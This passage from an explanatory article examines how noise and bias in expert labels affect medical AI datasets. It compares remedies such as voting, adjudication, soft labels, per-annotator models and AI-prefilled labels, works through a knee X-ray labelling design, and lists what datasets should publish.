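In December 2026, these Article 10 duties did not yet bind makers of AI medical devices. The 2024 text applies them to AI in regulated products from August 2027 and to other high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to no later than August 2028 for regulated products and December 2027 for the other uses. In December 2026, the duties therefore applied to recruitment software under the original timetable but not under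 the postponed one. The current consolidated text shows which timetable is in force.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the subject through non-binding guidance. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled medical devices, it asks manufacturers to describe how they established the reference standard, what expertise and instructions the annotators had, and how they handled disagreements. These descriptions would give the agency much of the information that published papers leave out, but hospitals and patients might not see it.

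Article 10 of the EU AI Act and the FDA's guidance generally do not cover the preferences that lawyers, engineers or doctors supply to train a general-purpose language model. Both become relevant when a company builds the model into a high-risk system or a medical device, but by then the original votes and the records of who cast them may no longer exist.

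## Which remedies reduce the errors, and which only hide them?

Most remedies for unreliable labels make experts appear to agree more, but only some do this by removing errors. The others remove the disagreement and leave the errors in place, so the dataset looks better without being more accurate.

| Remedy | Occasion noise | Level noise | Pattern noise | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or average | Reduces | Reduces, if the panel is mixed | Reduces | Leaves, and hides dissent |
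| Discussion until consensus | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces, or adopts one expert's view | Corrects only what a panel member notices |
| Soft labels | Record the spread | Record the spread | Record the spread | Leave |
| Separate model output for each expert | Reduces | Corrects | Learns the stable part | Leaves |
| Clearer criteria | Little effect | Reduce | Reduce | May reduce or add |
| Fuller case information | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces, if a gap misled everyone |
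| Calibration session | Little effect | Reduces | May reduce | May add |
| Labels pre-filled by AI | Seem to reduce | Seem to reduce | Seem to reduce | May add |
| Comparison with known outcomes | No effect | Shows who is off | Shows who is off | Reveals |

### Majority vote

A majority vote handles slips well, because two careful labels outvote one careless one. But when the profession is divided on a case, the result depends on who is on the panel. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, showed this with chest X-rays. They used *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations*, by Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko (2019), in which eight radiologists each checked 500 images for 14 findings. The official answer was the majority vote of five of the eight. Abdalla and Fine formed other panels of five from the same eight radiologists and compared the answers those panels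 would have given.

There are 56 possible panels. How much the choice matters for a given image depends on how the eight radiologists split.

| Radiologists who say yes (of 8) | Panels of five that record a yes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 6 to 8 | 100% |

Agreement was above 90 per cent for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and for support devices such as tubes, so the choice of panel rarely mattered. It was low for pneumonia and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), where the "true" label depended heavily on which radiologists were assigned.

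The comparison probably understates the problem, because any two panels of five drawn from eight people share at least two members. Panels with no members in common would differ more. But the radiologists saw only the images, without the patient's history, and they might disagree less in a clinic.

A vote can also err in a consistent direction. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that majority votes may miss difficult but critical findings. An alternative is to record a finding if any reader reports it. If three independent readers each miss 40 per cent of 300 ill patients and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of 700 healthy ones, like the expert in the earlier example, a majority vote finds 194 of the ill patients and raises 5 false alarms. The any-reader rule finds 281 and raises 100 false alarms. Which rule is better depends on how much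 harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

Some developers let only selected experts vote on labels. This reduces errors if the developers select for accuracy, but the most "learnable" of the Glasgow consultants were just those whose labels a model could most easily imitate, not necessarily the most accurate.

### Discussion until consensus

Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or by the decision of a further expert. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied it with photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and the table compares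 everyone's grades with the specialists' final decisions.

| Who graded | Share of moderate or worse disease detected |
|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9%, 75.2% and 76.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 83.8% |

The specialists finally graded 210 images as moderate or worse. In their earlier vote, they had graded 25 of those images below moderate, including 22 as free of disease. A developer who had stopped at the vote would have stored those 22 as healthy eyes.

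Adjudication changed the grade of 113 of the 1,813 images, raising 97 and lowering 16. The upward shift makes sense if the specialists were overlooking small lesions, since a specialist who has found one can point it out for the others to check. But it could also mean that the person arguing for disease tends to win. Krause and colleagues measured the vote against the outcome of the discussion, so their figures depend on the discussion being right.

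One specialist's first grades agreed more closely with the final decisions than the other two specialists' did (weighted kappa of 0.91, against 0.82 and 0.80). This specialist may have been the most accurate of the three or the most persuasive, and the published figures are consistent with either. If one person wins every argument, the adjudicated label is that person's label, with all its noise, at three times the cost. The risk is greater when panel members differ in rank. In another common arrangement, a senior expert settles disputes alone, so that expert's bias affects the labels for all the hardest cases.

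In a more recent study, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), one radiologist and two trainees graded knee X-rays for arthritis and then met to settle their differences. The panel followed no fixed rule, so two images with the same three initial grades could end up with different final ones. That may be legitimate, because the images themselves differed, but nobody can tell from the final grades whether the panel saw a real difference or the discussion just went differently.

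Anonymous written discussion would reduce the influence of rank. A developer can also store each expert's grades from before and after the discussion, which shows who changed their mind and how often. The strongest test is to give a second panel a sample of the same cases and see whether it reaches the same decisions.

Adjudication, in which specialists discuss their disagreements, removes some errors that a majority vote would keep. Krause and colleagues found that discussion was critical for catching dust specks that had been marked as lesions. If two specialists mistake a speck for a lesion, they outvote the third, but in a discussion the third can persuade them. If all three make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to discuss. A developer could partly fix this by also sending the panel a random sample of its unanimous cases, although the same three people may well repeat the error.

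Discussion helps with some findings more than others. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, a majority vote improved agreement on every chest X-ray finding, and adjudication through discussion improved it further for some, including fractures and collapsed lungs. These results show how reproducible the labels were, which is easier to establish than whether they were correct.

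Discussion is slow, so it is best kept for the cases where errors do the most harm. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 0.22 per cent of the images they used to develop their model, and used those images to choose between versions of the model. The new model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier one. They attribute much of the improvement to the adjudicated images, but they had also enlarged the training set, sharpened the images and changed the network. They didn't test the new model without adjudication.

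Their evidence for adjudicating test labels is stronger. When they increased the image resolution, the AUC for detecting any disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated labels. On the majority labels, the same change seemed to bring a gain of less than 1 per cent, so a team that relied on those labels might have abandoned a useful improvement.

### Keeping the experts' answers apart

A developer can also train on the disagreement instead of settling it. The simplest way is to use soft labels. If three of five experts see a tumour, the label is 0.6, and the training penalty is smallest when the model also outputs 0.6. Training on all five answers as separate examples has the same effect, so a team that has kept every answer doesn't need to compute soft labels.

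Majority voting distorts these probabilities. If 60 per cent of the profession would say yes to a certain kind of case, panels of three record a yes 65 per cent of the time and panels of five 68 per cent. A soft label avoids this false certainty but doesn't explain the split. A label of 0.6 may reflect a blurred image, two strict readers or two schools of thought. If all five experts make the same mistake, the soft label is identical to a hard one.

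*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wright and Augenstein in which soft labels from crowdworkers gave better estimates of uncertainty than majority votes. *STABLEVAL* applies the idea to testing AI systems. It estimates each annotator's error rates with a method like Dawid and Skene's, then gives an answer that is probably right partial credit, such as 0.7 of a point, instead of a full point or nothing. To measure stability, Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly dropped some annotators and checked whether the systems kept the same ranking.

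Partial credit gave the most stable rankings, and majority vote the least stable, on a set of chatbot comparisons where annotators were unanimous only 16.6 per cent of the time. Every method gave the same ranking on a set about abusive conversations, where unanimity was 78.4 per cent. Majority vote was slightly more stable on medical summaries, which had few annotators. Partial credit therefore seems to help only when annotators disagree substantially and there are enough labels to estimate who is reliable. The method also assumes that annotators err independently, and a ranking can be perfectly stable because they all share the same bias.

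Soft labels discard the experts' identities, but a model can keep them by having a separate output for each expert. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network with 31 outputs to grade eye photographs. There was one output for each of 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one for all the other doctors combined. Each output learned to predict its own doctor's grades. If a doctor hadn't graded an image, training on that image left the doctor's output unchanged. All 31 outputs shared the rest of the network, so each doctor's labels helped it learn what disease looks like.

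For a new photograph, the system averages the 31 predictions. A second version also learns how much weight to give each doctor. It combines the predictions for doctors who didn't grade an image and adjusts their weights until the combination predicts the grades of the doctors who did. The networks were tested on 3,547 photographs with adjudicated grades.

| Training method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
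| Average of the doctors' opinions (soft labels) | 23.8% |
| Labels estimated by an EM method | 23.7% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.9% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.6% |

The best version made about 115 fewer mistakes than the network trained on soft labels. The doctors agreed with one another only 55.4 per cent of the time and with their own earlier grades 70.7 per cent, so there was plenty of noise to remove. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not reduce the errors further.

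Like the Dawid–Skene model, the system can't detect bias that the doctors share, because it gives high weight to doctors whose labels help predict other doctors' labels.

Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, proposed adding a "crowd layer" to the network during training. The network estimates the right answer, and the crowd layer converts that estimate into a prediction of each annotator's label, using a small table of numbers for each person. If one annotator often labels coasts as open country, training adjusts that annotator's table to account for the habit, and the network no longer learns from those mistakes that coasts are open country. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses the network's own estimate.

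The crowd layer was tested on photographs of eight kinds of scene, labelled by crowdworkers who were right 69.2 per cent of the time. Training on majority votes gave an accuracy of 76.7 per cent, and the crowd layer raised this to 83.2 per cent. Training on the true labels gave 90.0 per cent, so the crowd layer recovered about half of the accuracy lost to bad labels. Guan and colleagues' weighted method reached 82.4 per cent on the same data, close enough to the crowd layer's result that the difference could be due to chance.

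For numerical scores, the extra layer can be just one number per annotator, added to the network's estimate. This directly corrects level noise, the differences in how strict annotators are. In a test on predicting film ratings from reviews, a network with this layer explained 39 per cent of the variance, compared with 31 per cent for training on average scores and 46 per cent for training on the true ratings.

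The crowd layer can correct an annotator only by comparison with the others. If everyone scores films a point too high, the network can learn the higher scores and leave every correction at zero. Rodrigues and Pereira assume that bad annotators aren't the vast majority.

These networks are small by current standards, and comparable measurements on professional labels with recent models are scarce. But the reason for keeping labellers' identities doesn't depend on model size. If two psychiatrists hold different but defensible standards, a separate output for each lets a developer choose between them openly. Averaging the outputs, as Guan and colleagues did, produces the same kind of compromise as averaging the scores.

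### Preventing errors before labelling starts

Clearer criteria reduce level noise by giving everyone the same threshold. Some of the retina specialists had been counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision as a warning sign, while the protocol specified one. Voting would not have revealed that they were using different criteria. The specialists also found grey areas in the standard grading scale, and many of their disputes ended once they agreed on more precise definitions.

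All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. This helps consistency, but a competent doctor who follows the ordinary definitions will look less accurate on the test than they would by the standard clinics use.

The wording of the labels also affects agreement. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays on two occasions. They agreed most on broad, descriptive labels, and the less experienced ones found specific, interpretive labels difficult. A developer could therefore ask for "shadow in the lower lung" instead of "pneumonia". The labels would be more consistent, but a model trained on them would no longer give the diagnosis a doctor wants, and someone would still have to interpret the shadow. Stricter guidelines can also produce agreement on answers that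 nobody believes, as Aroyo and Welty found with medical sentences.

Giving experts more information about each case helps when they would otherwise fill gaps with different assumptions, which the HealthBench results suggest is common. It can also correct a shared bias if lacking a particular fact misled everybody. But some information introduces a shared bias. For example, if every scan comes with a note reading "suspected pneumonia", the whole panel may lean towards pneumonia. A developer can test for this by removing the note from a random half of the cases.

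In a calibration session, experts label practice cases together and discuss their differences. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers did this for 90 minutes, and the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores was still only 0.269. There was no comparison group, so reliability might have been even lower without the session. A longer session might have brought them closer, but it can also move everyone towards the leader's standard, which raises agreement even if that standard is wrong. The team should therefore test the experts on cases with known outcomes before and after the session, to see whether their errors shrink as well as their disagreements.

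Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. Showing the cases to each expert in a different random order stops this drift from affecting the same cases every time. Beck also notes that when the design of a task biases every label, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias.

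### Labels that an AI system fills in first

To save time, many projects have an AI system suggest a label and ask a person to correct it. Beck found that having non-experts check a language model's labels substantially reduced the need for specialists, even for the technical task of extracting emissions figures from company reports.

Pre-filled labels show every annotator the same suggestion, so they can turn variance that averaging would have reduced into shared bias that remains after averaging. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite earlier work which found that mistakes follow a more systematic pattern when people correct suggestions than when they label from scratch. They also point out that agreement between annotators can overstate quality if one suggestion influences several of them.

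In their own experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures presented as the work of an AI system. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Paying bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, nor did making the first three figures all correct or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures.

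Every version of the task included suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have done without them. The researchers measured scepticism rather than assigning it, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason, such as working more carefully. The effect of the extra work is better established because the researchers randomly assigned who had to do it. That effect also suggests making it as much work to accept a label as to reject it, for example by having annotators type in the figure either way.

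*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that language models' suggestions influenced crowdworkers on subjective tasks, but left open whether domain experts would resist them better. *ROBoto2* (2025), which presents a tool that drafts assessments of clinical trials for experts to edit, does not rule out that seeing the drafts influences the experts. The retina specialists who corrected an AI model's outlines kept nearly all of its boundaries.

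Frequent editing doesn't prove that annotators judged independently either. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators accepted only 24.2 per cent of the suggested video segments unchanged. But they may have adjusted suggested segments where they would have drawn quite different ones from scratch. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) describes a similar tendency when people review one another's work, because agreeing is easier than tedious checking.

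A flawed reference standard can make AI assistance look more useful than it is. Baltay and colleagues had 51 secondary-school students label 50 knee X-rays with and without help from an AI classifier, which had been trained on the same public collection that supplied the reference answers. Measured against those answers, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 per cent without help to 65.3 per cent with it. The researchers then rescored the students against the answers of their own panel, which considered only 27 of the images clear enough to classify. On those 27 images, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent with help, a difference that could be due to chance.

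The two results differ less than they appear to. Help multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23 when scored against the official answers and by 1.16 when scored against the panel's, and the second estimate is less certain because it rests on only 27 images. The panel members also agreed poorly in their initial grades, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18. The study is a good warning about circular scoring, but it doesn't establish that the students' gains weren't real.

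The students had to give their own answer before they saw the classifier's. Expert projects can copy this and store both answers. They can also withhold the classifier's suggestion on a random share of cases. If experts mark tumours on 12 per cent of 1,000 scans with suggestions and 9 per cent of 1,000 without, the suggestions are probably changing the labels, because the 3-point difference exceeds its margin of error of about 2.7 points. Finding out which rate is closer to the truth still requires biopsies or another outside check.

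### A design for a new project

Suppose a developer hires 12 radiologists to score the damage in 5,000 knee X-rays for training, and nine others, from different hospitals, to score 300 for testing.

| Part of the project | Cases | Labels per case | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases that everyone scores | 150 | 12 | 1,800 |
| Hidden repeats of some of those cases | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Remaining training cases | 4,850 | 1 | 4,850 |
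| Test cases | 300 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Total | | | 9,710 |

This takes 83 per cent more labels than scoring every case once. The software assigns the remaining training cases at random and records who scored what. The repeats appear unmarked among new cases a few weeks later. Fifty of the shared training cases and 100 of the test cases come from patients who also had a more detailed MRI scan, which the radiologists don't see.

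The shared cases separate the sources of variance. Suppose the scores have a total variance of 1, divided as follows:

- real or agreed differences between knees: 0.269
- level noise: 0.250
- pattern noise: 0.331
- occasion noise: 0.150

The developer calculates level noise from the differences between the radiologists' average scores, and occasion noise from half the average squared difference between first and repeated scores. The remaining noise is pattern noise. A single radiologist's reliability (the single-rater ICC) is 0.269, the same as for the psychiatrists.

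Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of experts needed per case for a target reliability R, where r is the reliability of one expert:

k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

For a target of 0.75, the developer needs (0.75 × 0.731) / (0.269 × 0.25) = 8.2 radiologists per test case, which rounds up to nine. A target of 0.60 would take five, and 0.90 would take 25. It costs less to correct part of the noise first. Subtracting each radiologist's usual strictness from their scores removes the level noise and raises r to 0.269 / 0.75 = 0.36. Six radiologists are then enough for 0.75, which would save 900 test labels.

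One label is enough for most training cases. *AI Deployment* (2024) makes the same distinction between test data, which must be very good, and training data, which can tolerate noise.

Averaging several experts' labels reduces the variance but not the bias they share. If all the radiologists score knees half a point too high, the expected squared error falls from 0.98 with one radiologist to 0.33 with nine and 0.26 with a hundred, but never below 0.25, the square of the bias. The shared bias doesn't affect the ICC, so a high ICC doesn't rule it out.

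A bias that affects only some cases can even make the panel look more reliable. Suppose the radiologists all give higher scores to blurred images, and this habit, which is unrelated to the damage, contributes 0.10 of the ICC of 0.269. The ICC counts the habit as a real difference between knees because all the radiologists share it. The average of nine scores then has a calculated reliability of 0.77, but real damage accounts for only 48 per cent of the variance in that average.

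The MRI scans can reveal both problems, provided the developer can convert their results to the same scale. The number of scanned patients matters more than the number of radiologists. If the panel's average error varies from knee to knee with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 50 knees give the average bias to within about 0.2 points, which is enough to detect a bias of 0.5 points but not one of 0.1. Outcomes need checking too. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) points out that in endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, even surgical and laboratory findings vary with the person interpreting them.

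Using a separate panel to label the test data stops the model from scoring well just by copying the habits of the experts who labelled its training data. For this reason, Guan and colleagues removed from the training data every grade by a doctor who had also graded test images, so they could not train on the labels of their most specialised doctors. Recruiting the test panel from other hospitals also makes a shared bias less likely, although radiologists everywhere may have learned the same flawed scale.

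The developer should run the shared cases before paying for the other 4,850 labels. If level noise is large, the radiologists need a clearer threshold. If pattern noise is large, their reasons for scoring the most disputed knees as they did may reveal a gap in the criteria. If the scores differ from the MRI results in a consistent direction, hiring more radiologists of the same kind would waste money.

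### What a dataset should publish

Abdalla and Fine could compare panels only because someone had kept the eight radiologists' separate answers. They recommend that developers report measures of label noise and justify their choice of categories. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, likewise propose auditing the noise in test sets that people have labelled. For others to check a dataset of expert labels, its creators should publish:

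- every individual label, including repeats, with a code for the expert and the date
- each expert's label before and after any discussion, and the rule for combining labels
- the experts' qualifications, workplaces and training for the task
- the full instructions, with a record of any changes during the project
- what the experts could see, including any AI suggestion and whether they answered before seeing it
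- the counts behind each agreement figure, and the reliability of a single expert as well as of the panel
- results on cases with known outcomes, and how those outcomes were established
- which experts labelled the training cases, which labelled the test cases, and whether any did both

Privacy is a reasonable objection, because a labeller's code, specialty and hospital may be enough to identify them in a small field. Publishing broader categories, such as a region instead of a hospital, reduces this risk and still lets others measure level noise. If even these categories are too revealing, a dataset's creators can share the full records only with researchers who agree not to pass them on, much as the CheXpert team does with its radiologists' labels.
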